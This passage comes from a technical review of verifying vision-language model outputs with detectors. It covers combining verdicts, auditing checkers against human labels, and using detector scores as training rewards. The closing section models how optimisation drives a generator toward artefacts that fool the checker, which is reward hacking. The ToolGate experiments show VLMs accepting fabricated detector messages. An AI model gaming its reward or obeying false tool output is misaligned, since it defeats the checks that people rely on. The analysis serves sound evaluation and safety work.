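The best rule can depend on the type of claim and on whether the tool supports or contradicts it. When a detector checks counts, its errors are mostly false alarms, so a count that matches the claim is good evidence for it even if the judge disagrees, while a different count is a reason to look again.

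The rates aren't enough to predict what happens when the judge receives the tool's output as evidence, because that depends on how much the judge trusts that output.

### When the errors overlap

Now suppose the judge misses all 50 false claims that the tool misses, plus 30 others, and that the tool also rejects every true claim the judge rejects. The individual error rates are the same as before, but "either" now catches fewer false claims and raises fewer false alarms, while the other two rules make more errors in total:

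| Rule | False claims caught | False alarms | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if either objects | 150 | 120 | 170 |
| Reject only if both object | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| Person decides disagreements | 150 | 80 | 130 |

"Either" now gives the same verdicts as the tool alone, and "both" gives the same verdicts as the judge alone. The judge and tool agree on 930 claims, so the person sees only the other 70. But 14% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, compared with 4% when the errors were independent.

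Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. If m_J and m_T are the judge's and the tool's miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m_J × m_T + ρ × √(m_J(1 − m_J) × m_T(1 − m_T))

If the errors of the judge and the tool have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 16% of the false claims, so flagging a claim when either one rejects it catches 167 of the 200. To measure this overlap, developers can label a sample of claims and count the false ones that both accept. If the errors were independent, both would accept about 20 of the 200 false claims.

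Judges and detectors probably make some of the same errors, because they often learn from the same photos, some share a type of image encoder, and a tiny or half-hidden cup is hard for any model to see. But the overlap can't be complete, since GroundCount's best combination of VLM and detector did better than either alone. Few studies report how often a judge and a tool fail on the same claims, so the size of the overlap is mostly unknown.

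### Adding the detector's score to the judge's

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, let the detector push the judge's verdict in one direction without overruling it. Their method checks whether an object is present. It searches for the object with four wordings, such as "handbag" and "a photo of handbag", and calculates two scores from OWL-ViT's results:

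- The semantic score is the average of the best detection scores for the four wordings.
- The spatial score is high if the four best boxes mark the same place. It multiplies the share of wordings in the largest group of overlapping boxes, the average IoU within that group, and a measure of how clearly each best box beats the runner-up.

The evidence score S is the square root of the product of the semantic and spatial scores. Suppose the semantic score is 0.5. If all four boxes nearly coincide, the spatial score might be 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which makes S 0.60. If the boxes are in four different places, the method sets the first two factors to 0.25 each, so the spatial score drops to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 and S drops to 0.16.

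The program then adjusts the judge's margin, which is the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no":

new margin = old margin + λ × (S − τ)

Here τ is the neutral level of evidence and λ sets the detector's influence. With λ = 3 and an assumed τ of 0.3, an S of 0.16 lowers the margin by 0.42. This changes a "yes" with a margin of 0.4 to a "no", but a "yes" with a margin of 2 remains a "yes". At λ = 0 the answer depends only on the judge's scores, and at a very high λ the detector's evidence determines it. The method works only with judges that expose their raw scores.

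Ren and colleagues tested three older VLMs on POPE. The absent objects in POPE's questions are chosen at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the photo ("adversarial").

| Judge | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.3% → 88.5% | 84.8% → 86.6% | 79.9% → 83.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 80.3% → 88.1% | 71.8% → 84.6% | 67.8% → 80.8% |
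| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 76.1% → 85.8% | 70.5% → 83.7% | 64.8% → 77.2% |

The weaker judges improved everywhere, but the strongest one got worse on the easy questions. The detector's own accuracy isn't reported, so the weaker judges may mostly be repeating its answers.

The effect of λ is clearest on one adversarial set, where LLaVA's published scores imply 3,000 questions. If half of them are about objects that are present, as is usual for POPE, the scores also give the number of each kind of error:

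| λ | Accuracy | Absent objects accepted | Present objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 550 | 118 |
| 2 | 82.1% | 311 | 226 |
| 5 | 80.6% | 164 | 418 |

At λ = 2, the detector corrected 240 wrong answers (36% of them) and changed 109 right answers to wrong ones (4.7% of them). At these rates, checking raises accuracy only if the judge is wrong more than about 11.5% of the time. This fits the results above. LLaVA was wrong on 9.7% of the random questions, where the method lowered its accuracy, and on 15% or more of the others.

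Free descriptions have no yes-or-no margin to adjust, so the method deletes objects with a low S from them. On 500 photos, this reduced the share of LLaVA's descriptions with at least one invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects at random reduced it only to 43.4%, so the evidence clearly helps. But at least 217 of the method's 464 deletions, nearly half, must have removed real objects. The descriptions originally mentioned 373 invented objects, 1,158 real ones and 38 without a clear label. Since 164 descriptions still contained an invented object after the deletions, at most 247 of the deleted objects can have been invented or unclear.

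In the same study, on adversarial questions, a present object got a higher spatial score than an absent one only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The detector may therefore mistakenly find the same absent objects as the VLM, although a weak detector could also score this low without sharing the VLM's errors.

Running the same detector again with different wording is a poor substitute for using a second tool. Averaging the detector's scores across four wordings raised LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial set only from 80.20% to 80.47%. Also comparing the positions of the boxes raised it to 81.97%.

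### When a correction makes the answer worse

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, argue that a model shouldn't see an answer before it checks the image. If the answer mentions a boat, a model that reads it first may look at the water and confirm the boat. Their method, TIGER, keeps the two apart:

1. The VLM lists facts from the image in a fixed format, such as (trucks, count, 2), before any answer exists.
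2. It writes the answer, then lists the answer's claims in the same format without looking at the image.
3. A program compares the lists and gives each claim a risk of (1 − support) + w × conflict. Support is the claim's similarity to the closest fact, conflict is the strongest contradiction, and w is a weight (0.5 for image descriptions).
4. The VLM looks at the image again and re-examines only the riskiest fifth of the claims.
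5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat on the corrected answer, for up to five rounds.

They compared TIGER with simple self-feedback, in which the VLM criticises its answer with the image in view, and with a new run of Woodpecker. The table gives the share of image descriptions with at least one invented object:

| Model | No correction | Self-feedback | Woodpecker | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
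| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The title's warning is fair but doesn't hold for every model. Self-feedback made two of the four models worse, and for Qwen the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Woodpecker made only Qwen worse, and even there invented objects remained at about 7% of all objects mentioned, so the rewritten descriptions may just have mentioned more objects.

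Zhao and colleagues don't examine why Woodpecker failed on Qwen. One possible reason is that the detector searches only for things the answer mentions. If the answer mentions a boat that isn't in the image, Grounding DINO searches for a boat, and a false detection then counts as evidence that the boat is there.

The paper's own test of this explanation used 1,000 photos that lack an object one would expect, such as a beach without an umbrella. Self-feedback mentioned the missing object in 5% of cases, and TIGER's list of risky claims mentioned it in 2%. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the measure counts every mention, including a correct warning that there is no umbrella.

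Listing what is in the image first seems to matter more than which model makes the list. When Grounding DINO made the list instead of the VLM, 5.5% of the descriptions contained an invented object, close to the 5.0% with the VLM's list. But the detector's list had no colours, relations or counts, and the descriptions corrected with it were less similar to human-written ones.

TIGER also works well when some of its evidence is missing. Deleting 30% of the facts raised the share of descriptions with an invented object only from 5.0% to 5.4%, probably because a missing fact leads to another look at the image instead of an immediate rejection. TIGER still isn't safe for every type of claim, as answers to counting and attribute questions on MMHal-Bench became slightly less similar to the reference answers. However, the benchmark has only 96 questions across eight categories.

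### Trusting the tool too little or too much

A judge that receives the tool's output can fail in two opposite ways: it can ignore a correct result or accept a wrong one.

*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in a system that gives VLMs a detector, a text reader, a depth model and other tools. Kimi K3 diagnosed 9,893 failed attempts by Qwen3-VL-8B, and its labels matched human annotators' labels in 92 of 100 sampled cases. In counting and locating objects, 75% of the failures came from wrong tool output, mostly in pictures with more than 25 objects. Correct output that the model ignored or couldn't use accounted for only 3% to 8% of failures in each type of task. Because the diagnosis covers only failures, it doesn't show how often the model noticed a wrong result and rejected it.

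The low share of ignored results probably depends on how the system presents them. With raw tool output, Qwen3-VL-8B's average on general questions about images fell from 58.0 to 52.4. Adding full tool instructions and turning the output into labelled pictures and short descriptions raised it to 56.1. Letting the model reuse earlier images and data raised it to 59.8.

Zooming models can ignore a tool more completely. When Wang and colleagues replaced the crops with noise in their audit of such models, DeepEyes answered in one example without mentioning that anything was wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised a blank crop as a tool failure and went back to the original image, but it then guessed what a glove was made of from the materials common in kitchens, without checking.

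Trusting the tool too much can do more damage. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a VLM photos that certainly contained a given object, along with a made-up detector message. The VLM's average probability of saying that the object was visible was 0.993 when the message confirmed it, but 0.142 when the message falsely reported that the detector had found nothing. Telling the VLM to distrust tool output that contradicts the image raised the latter probability only to 0.461.

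Real tool errors changed correct answers less often. In a sample of calls by Qwen3-VL-30B, the tool returned something wrong in 309 cases where the model had the right answer, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (14%). This is a rough estimate, since a VLM labelled the tool results and two labelling runs disagreed on 35% of the cases. The rate may be lower than in the experiment because many wrong results don't directly contradict the model's answer, whereas "no target object detected" does.

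Of 15,782 tool calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to block calls that seem unlikely to help, before their output can mislead the model. The classifier cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 with little change in accuracy.

These results suggest that VLMs may trust a tool's written statements too readily and pay too little attention to the images it returns, although the tests used different models. A pipeline should therefore save the judge's verdict before the judge sees the tool's output. Otherwise the judge may repeat the tool's mistake, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

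How much to trust the tool also depends on how strong the judge is. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on CountQA, a counting benchmark, tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 32.0 to 48.6 but GPT-6 Astra's only from 82.0 to 86.4. A rule that lets the tool overrule a weak judge may worsen a strong judge's verdicts.

### Why "nothing detected" is weaker evidence

A detector marks each object it finds with a box that the judge or a person can inspect. An empty result could mean that the object is absent, too small, partly hidden or described with the wrong words. In an example from *ToolVision* (2026), a search for "black shelving unit" failed, but a search for "ladder with black base" found the object at once.

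Suppose a cup is equally likely to be present or absent, and the detector reports an absent cup 5% of the time. The chance that there really is a cup then depends on how often the detector finds cups of that kind:

| Kind of cup | Found if present | Chance of a cup after a detection | Chance of a cup after no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and fully visible | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Partly hidden | 70% | 93% | 24% |
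| Tiny | 30% | 86% | 42% |

When cups are tiny, a detection is still good evidence that one is present, but an empty result is almost no evidence that none is. With a very low confidence threshold, an empty result can become the stronger evidence. If the detector finds 98% of cups but also reports one in 30% of cases where there is none, a detection raises the chance of a cup from 50% to only 77%, while an empty result lowers it to 3%.

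When a search finds few objects or none, a second search can make that result more convincing if it differs enough from the first. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the model searched twice for the same objects and combined the masks in code, which corrected an undercount.

### When the verdict should be "cannot tell"

A pipeline should leave a claim undecided if both possible verdicts would cost more, on average, than giving none. If P is the probability that the claim is false, accepting it costs P times the cost of a miss, and rejecting it costs (1 − P) times the cost of a false alarm. In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose a miss costs 2, a false alarm 1 and an undecided claim 0.5:

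| Who objects | P | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3% | 0.06 | 0.97 | Accept |
| Judge only | 31% | 0.61 | 0.69 | Cannot tell |
| Tool only | 36% | 0.71 | 0.64 | Cannot tell |
| Both | 88% | 1.76 | 0.12 | Reject |

If the penalty for leaving a claim undecided were 0.7 instead, following the tool in every disagreement would give the lowest penalty overall. The penalty for an undecided claim is low if a person can check it later and high if someone needs the verdict immediately.

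Some claims should stay undecided even when the judge and the tool agree, for example if the writing on a sign is illegible in the original file. The same applies if the tool didn't run properly. A cup detector that crashes may leave an empty list of boxes, just as it would for a photo without cups. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes this problem in AI systems that search software for security holes. One of them treats any model reply that doesn't begin with "TRUE" as a sign that the code is safe. The paper proposes recording "not analyzed" separately from "clean", which would work equally well for images.

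Checks of visual claims often fail to distinguish claims that contradict the evidence from claims that have no match in it. In Zhao and colleagues' version of Woodpecker, the program skips an object if Grounding DINO finds nothing, and the model is later prompted to drop unsupported statements, so a real object that the detector missed can disappear from the answer. TIGER's risk score can be the same for a contradicted claim and an unmatched one. In their video tests, the scoring program counts "hard to tell" as "no".

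In the example, leaving all 266 disagreements undecided gives 734 verdicts, of which 32 (4%) are wrong. That error rate means little without the number of undecided claims, since a pipeline could lower it further by deciding only the easiest claims.

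## Testing the tools against human judgement

Developers need to know how often the checker is wrong to choose a threshold, decide when to call a tool, or settle a disagreement. They can measure this by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of the images and claims it will be used on.

### How to audit a checker

An audit takes five steps:

1. Draw a separate sample for each type of claim, such as counts, colours and positions, because a good average can hide one bad type.
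2. Have several people label each case without seeing the checker's verdict, and take the majority.
3. Report misses and false alarms separately.
4. Compare the checker's agreement with people to the people's agreement with one another.
5. Repeat the audit when the images or the checker change.

The sample has to contain enough errors to measure how often a checker misses them. If an image generator is right 95% of the time, 300 of its images include only about 15 wrong ones. A checker that accepts three of them has a measured miss rate of 20%, with a standard error of about 10 points. With 200 wrong images, the standard error would be under 3 points. Weaker generators can supply more wrong images, although their mistakes may be easier to spot.

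Labelling only the images that the checker rejected saves work but can't reveal errors that it missed. *EPIC* (2026), a method for generating images, includes such an audit. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's pipeline had rejected and judged 190 (84%) correct. This suggests that the pipeline raised many false alarms, though GPT-5.5 may be wrong about some of them, and the audit didn't cover the images that the pipeline had accepted.

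Labellers also need a way to mark images that can't be judged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, had people decide whether an image was countable before counting. In a mixed sample, two annotators gave the same count for 98% of the images that both considered countable. For pictures of traffic lights, they agreed only 86% of the time on whether an image was countable, a disagreement that counts alone would not have shown.

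### GenEval in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues audited GenEval when they released it. Its 553 prompts cover six tasks, from drawing a single object to drawing two objects in different colours, and use only COCO's 80 classes. The pipeline works as follows:

1. Mask2Former, a segmenter trained on COCO, finds and outlines the objects. The confidence threshold is 0.3, or 0.9 for counting.
2. A program checks that the required objects are there. It then compares their number or their positions with the prompt.
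3. For colours, the program crops the image to the object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP choose the best-fitting colour.
4. The image passes only if every element is right.

The audit used 1,200 images: 400 from each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and 400 web images that CLIP had matched to the prompts. Five crowdworkers described each image, giving the number, colour and position of the objects. The whole study cost about $3,600. The table shows how often each method's verdicts matched the annotators', with a separately tuned CLIPScore threshold for each task:

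| Task | GenEval's pipeline | CLIPScore (ViT-H/14) | Annotators with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Two objects | 79.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Counting | 82.3% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| Colours | 80.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| Position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Two objects with two colours | 79.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Overall | 83.4% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the pipeline reached 91% and CLIPScore 87%. Ghosh and colleagues also report a 22-point lead over CLIPScore on counting. That figure matches the lead over the oldest CLIP model they tried, which scored 60.4%. The lead is 9 points over ViT-H/14, the model they chose for their main comparison.

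An overall agreement of 83% is more than 5 points below what a perfect checker would reach, even though the annotators agree with each other only 88% of the time. If each annotator is right 93.5% of the time and their errors are independent, two of them will agree 88% of the time. A perfect checker would then match a single annotator 93.5% of the time, and a checker that matches 83% of the time is right about 88% of the time.

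Nearly all of the single-object images were correct, so plain agreement on them means little, as with the mostly incorrect pictures for the position prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose people and a checker each accept 95% of the images, but the checker picks its images at random. They will still agree on about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, and kappa will be about 0. GenEval's kappa for single objects was also about 0, despite 95.3% agreement.

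Ghosh and colleagues also used the human labels to improve the pipeline. Raising the confidence threshold for counting from 0.3 to 0.9 increased kappa from 0.37 to 0.65, because it removed extra low-confidence boxes that the detector had put on images with several objects of the same kind. Choosing a threshold on the same labels used to test it can inflate agreement, so they repeatedly chose it on four fifths of the labels and tested it on the rest. Agreement on counting stayed at about 82%.

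They didn't report misses and false alarms separately, but people accepted 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images and 72% of IF-XL's, while the pipeline scored these generators at 50% and 61%. The human figures cover only 100 of the prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that false alarms already outnumbered misses in 2023.

### The audit of 2025

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator drew one image per prompt, and six also drew images from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three people judged each of the 7,742 images, and all three agreed on 85.1% of them. The table gives the results for the original prompts, and the calculation in its last column is explained below.

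| Generator | Pipeline's score | People's score | Difference in points | Difference if error rates were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
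| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 12.1 |

Gemini ranks third by the pipeline's score but first by human ratings. Researchers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval as progress, but errors of this size make many such comparisons meaningless. On the longer prompts, human judges scored Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini at 94.8% or higher, which leaves the benchmark little room to distinguish them.

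Kamath and colleagues blame the detector's errors on its training data. COCO's photos usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table that looked different, the detector labelled it a bench and the pipeline reported that there was no table. Bagel also correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, and the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or in people's hands, while birds are often in the sky.

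### Errors that cancel

A small difference between two totals doesn't show that the verdicts agree, because misses raise the checker's score and false alarms lower it. If h is the share of images that are correct, f the false alarm rate and m the miss rate, then

people's score − checker's score = h × f − (1 − h) × m

If the pipeline always rejected 14% of correct images and accepted 13% of wrong ones, it would wrongly reject 6.0% of all Stable Diffusion 2.1 images and wrongly accept 7.5%. Its verdicts would be wrong for 13.5% of images, but because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, the share of images it accepted would be only 1.5 points higher than the share that were correct.

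As generators improve, the detector has fewer wrong images to accept and more correct ones to reject, so its errors stop cancelling. The last column of the table shows the result for each generator if the two error rates stay fixed. These rates are invented to fit the table roughly, but they are also fairly consistent with the 83% agreement in 2023. They reproduce most of the growing difference, even though the detector never gets worse.

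The examples from Bagel show that unfamiliar images cause errors, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much of the trend such images explain. Gemini is the best evidence that they matter, because its difference is well above the calculated one and the pipeline must have rejected at least 19% of its correct images (17.7 / 93.1). Settling the question would require the misses and false alarms for each generator. Under either explanation, GenEval's scores are misleading for new generators.

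Human scores also vary between studies. People scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 57% in 2023 and 42.5% in 2025, but the two studies used different samples and asked different questions. In 2023 the annotators described each image in detail, while in 2025 they answered one yes-or-no question about whether it matched the prompt. The pipeline was too strict on this generator when compared with the 2023 score, and slightly too lenient when compared with the 2025 score.

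Li and colleagues found a more extreme case of errors cancelling out. They trained YOLO11s, a small detector, on labelled pictures of phones, chairs and traffic lights from two image generators. On other pictures from the same generators, its scores were 17.5 points lower than people's for phones, 10.8 lower for chairs and 42.2 higher for traffic lights. The average was only 4.6 points too high, but kappa was 0.016, so its verdicts matched people's barely more often than they would by chance.

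The error on traffic lights came from a rule that people applied and the detector did not. People rejected every picture in which one pole carried several signal heads, as the generator FLUX.2-dev often drew them. The detector counted the lights regardless, and it was right 98% of the time on the pictures that people considered countable. A tool with a low kappa may be measuring something different from what the annotators judged, which is worth checking before replacing it.

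### Asking a VLM about one element at a time

Kamath and colleagues replaced GenEval's detector with a VLM. They also wrote 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten elements. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two objects, two counts, two attributes and a relation. Half of the 40 objects used in the prompts are not in COCO.

They compared three ways of using a VLM as the judge:

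- VQAScore asks whether the image shows the whole prompt. The score is the probability that the VLM gives to "Yes".
- TIFA has an LLM turn the prompt into questions. The score is the share that the VLM answers as expected.
- Soft-TIFA, their own method, uses a template to ask one question about each element and records the probability that the VLM gives to the expected answer.

Soft-TIFA then averages the probabilities in two ways. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean (for seven elements, the seventh root of their product) is low if even one probability is low, so it indicates whether the whole image is right. For Flux.1-dev's picture of the bicycles and cows, the VLM gave the expected answer a probability of about 0.99 for five elements and almost 0 for both counts. The arithmetic mean is 0.71 and the geometric mean is 0.01.

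Kamath and colleagues compared scores like these with people's verdicts using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three correct images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong image. The correct image scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

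With Qwen3-VL-8B as the VLM, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. But with GPT-4o, VQAScore was slightly ahead of Soft-TIFA, at 91.2% to 90.6%.

All three figures partly reflect the mix of prompts. The eight generators succeeded on 43% of the prompts with three elements and on 1% of those with ten. Given the success rates for every length, ranking images only by how short their prompts are would give an AUROC of about 79%. Comparing only images whose prompts have the same number of elements would be a stricter test.

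AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether their level is right. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. Soft-TIFA's average for Gemini was 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of its images. That is 13.6 points too high, compared with 17.7 points too low for GenEval. Soft-TIFA's averages for the other seven generators were also too high, partly because probabilities rarely reach exactly 0 or 1. For a yes-or-no verdict, developers would have to choose a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show how many misses and false alarms that threshold would produce.

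The VLM was also too strict about verbs such as "chasing". On these verbs, Soft-TIFA gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0.

VLMs may become outdated much as detectors do. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's VLMs, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each VLM did worse on images from generators released after it. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because simple questions about single elements are easier to answer when the images are unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues warn that it could still decline over a longer period.

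### Whether a newer detector would do better

The comparison on GenEval 2's prompts included no detector. The study shows that one detector trained on COCO, with thresholds chosen in 2023, has become unreliable for scoring new generators, and that asking separate questions usually helps a VLM. It doesn't show that VLMs are better than current detectors. The old detector is still in use. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), for example, scores GenEval with the official Mask2Former.

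Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, provides the missing comparison. One judge applied GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, with thresholds tuned on 240 hand-labelled images. The other was Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered separate questions about each prompt. People labelled the same 796 images, two for each of 398 prompts. The published rates give these errors:

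| Judge | Wrong images accepted (misses) | Correct images rejected (false alarms) | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 with GenEval's rules | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 5% | 11% |
| Accept only if both accept | 9% | 17% | 15% |

The VLM made fewer errors in total but more than twice as many misses. Which of the two is the better judge depends on how serious a miss is, and a single agreement figure would not have shown this trade-off.

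The error rates also depended on where the images came from. Another VLM chose half of them, each as the best of 16 attempts, and the second half came from a generator trained with GenEval's pipeline as its reward. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 35% of the wrong images in the first half and 19% in the second. A wrong image that one VLM prefers to 15 others is likely to contain a mistake that VLMs overlook. The detector rejected 21% of the correct images in the first half and 10% in the second.

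Training a detector on the right kind of image can make it very accurate. Li and colleagues trained a second YOLO11s to count parts of objects: clover leaflets, drawer fronts, sockets and turbine blades. On 1,143 generated images outside its training set, kappa was 0.86 and the total score was within a point of people's. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 counted the clover leaflets correctly in only 60% and 57% of the countable images, although newer VLMs may do better. An ordinary YOLO11s trained on COCO did much worse on phones, chairs and traffic lights, with a kappa of 0.29. Choosing the best threshold for each class afterwards, on the same images, raised this to 0.52.

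Combining tools still helps when checking viewpoints. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) tests pictures whose prompts specify a reference frame. A pipeline with a detector, a segmenter, a depth model and a VLM that judges orientation gave the right verdict 87.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a VLM judge alone.

Agreement between VLMs can't replace human labels. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, three VLM judges agreed with one another on more than 96% of the questions, and the default judge agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions. But 117 questions required the judge to ground its answer in specific evidence from the image. The VLM matched people on 91.5% of these when it grounded its answers, and on only 68.4% when it was asked directly.

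### When to repeat the audit

A new generator can change a checker's error rates enough to change a ranking. In Li and colleagues' audit, people scored Qwen-Image 25.4 points above FLUX.2-dev. All 20 combinations of VLM and prompt format they tried reduced this lead, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. When they added a third generator, Z-Image, people scored it 4.7 points above FLUX.2-dev, but the VLM Qwen3.5-4B scored it below FLUX.2-dev in all four prompt formats. Most of this reversal came from traffic lights, where the VLM accepted many FLUX.2-dev pictures that people rejected.

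The way the software arranges the prompt also affects the results. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a few labelled example images before each question. Kappa was between 0.76 and 0.81 when the software placed each example next to its label, but fell to 0.33 when it placed all the example images before the text, away from their labels. The model, examples and test images were the same in both cases.

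If developers change only the checker, such as its model version, prompt or threshold, they can rerun it on images that people have already labelled. A new generator or a new kind of photo requires new labels. The labelling effort is moderate, since a few hundred images per claim type are usually enough to detect a large change, provided they include enough errors.

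## Using tool checks as rewards in training

An audit measures a checker's errors on images and answers that were not optimized to pass its checks. Using the checker's verdicts as a reward changes this, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including any that the checker accepts by mistake.

Take an invented image generator whose pictures of cups a detector checks. Before training, the pictures fall into three groups:

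- 40% are correct, and the detector accepts 85% of them.
- 59% have ordinary mistakes, such as a missing cup, and the detector accepts 10% of them.
- 1% have the wrong number of cups because of an artefact, such as two cups fused together, and the detector accepts all of them.

The detector accepts 11.5% of the wrong pictures, so an audit would find it fairly good. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's outputs differ from the original's. If training succeeds completely, the new share of each group is proportional to

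old share × e^(reward / β)

A smaller β allows more change:

| | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Artefacts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 59% | 1% | 0.41 |
| β = 0.1 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.86 |
| β = 0.04 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.93 |
| β = 0.02 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 1.00 |

The reward rises in every row, while the share of correct pictures first rises and then collapses. Nearly all the remaining mistakes are artefacts, so the detector now misses almost every wrong picture. GRPO rescales the rewards, so these values of β don't carry over to it, but the pattern should hold.

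The artefacts take over because the detector accepts them more often than it accepts correct pictures. If it accepted 85% of both, artefacts would never exceed 2.4% of the pictures. False alarms are therefore more dangerous in training than they look in an audit, because rejecting correct pictures gives an advantage to artefacts that reliably pass.

### How detections become a reward

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, give a common formula for counts:

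reward = 1 − |N_generated − N_requested| / N_requested

An image with five objects scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. Kim and Cho attribute this scoring formula to GenEval, although GenEval as Ghosh and colleagues described it accepts only the exact number. A similar formula for text in the image subtracts the share of letters that would have to change, so a sign that reads "OPEM" instead of "OPEN" also scores 0.75.

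Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-CoG*, use Grounding DINO to find the objects and then add up four terms:

- **Count:** the average of e^(−|detected − requested| / τ) over the objects with a requested number, where τ sets how quickly the reward drops.
- **Position:** the share of requested relations that hold when a program compares the centres of the boxes.
- **Colour:** the share of objects with the right colour, which CLIP identifies much as it does in GenEval.
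- **Overall impression:** the score of HPS, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

The paper prints the count formula without the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because the reward would then grow with the error. For four requested objects, and with τ set to 1 for illustration, the possible count rewards are:

| Objects detected | Exact match only | Linear formula | Exponential formula |
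|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Partial credit helps when a generator rarely gets the number right. If four images generated for the prompt "four cups" show 6, 6, 7 and 8 cups, exact matching gives them all 0 and GRPO has no training signal. The linear formula gives them 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the generator learns to draw fewer cups.

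All these formulas use the number of objects the detector finds, which may differ from the number in the picture. If the prompt asks for four cups and the detector tends to miss the one at the back, a correct picture scores 0.75 and a picture of five cups scores 1. The generator can raise its reward by spacing the cups further apart, which is harmless, or by adding a fifth cup, which makes the picture wrong.

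### Training on GenEval's own score

Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to generators that turn random noise into an image in a series of steps. The steps are normally deterministic, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness to each one to produce different attempts that can be compared. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 5,600 training steps raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. A separate reward for legible writing raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92. A later variant, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 0.97 on GenEval in 3,800 steps. Flow-GRPO's developers reported very little reward hacking and no appreciable loss of image quality or diversity.

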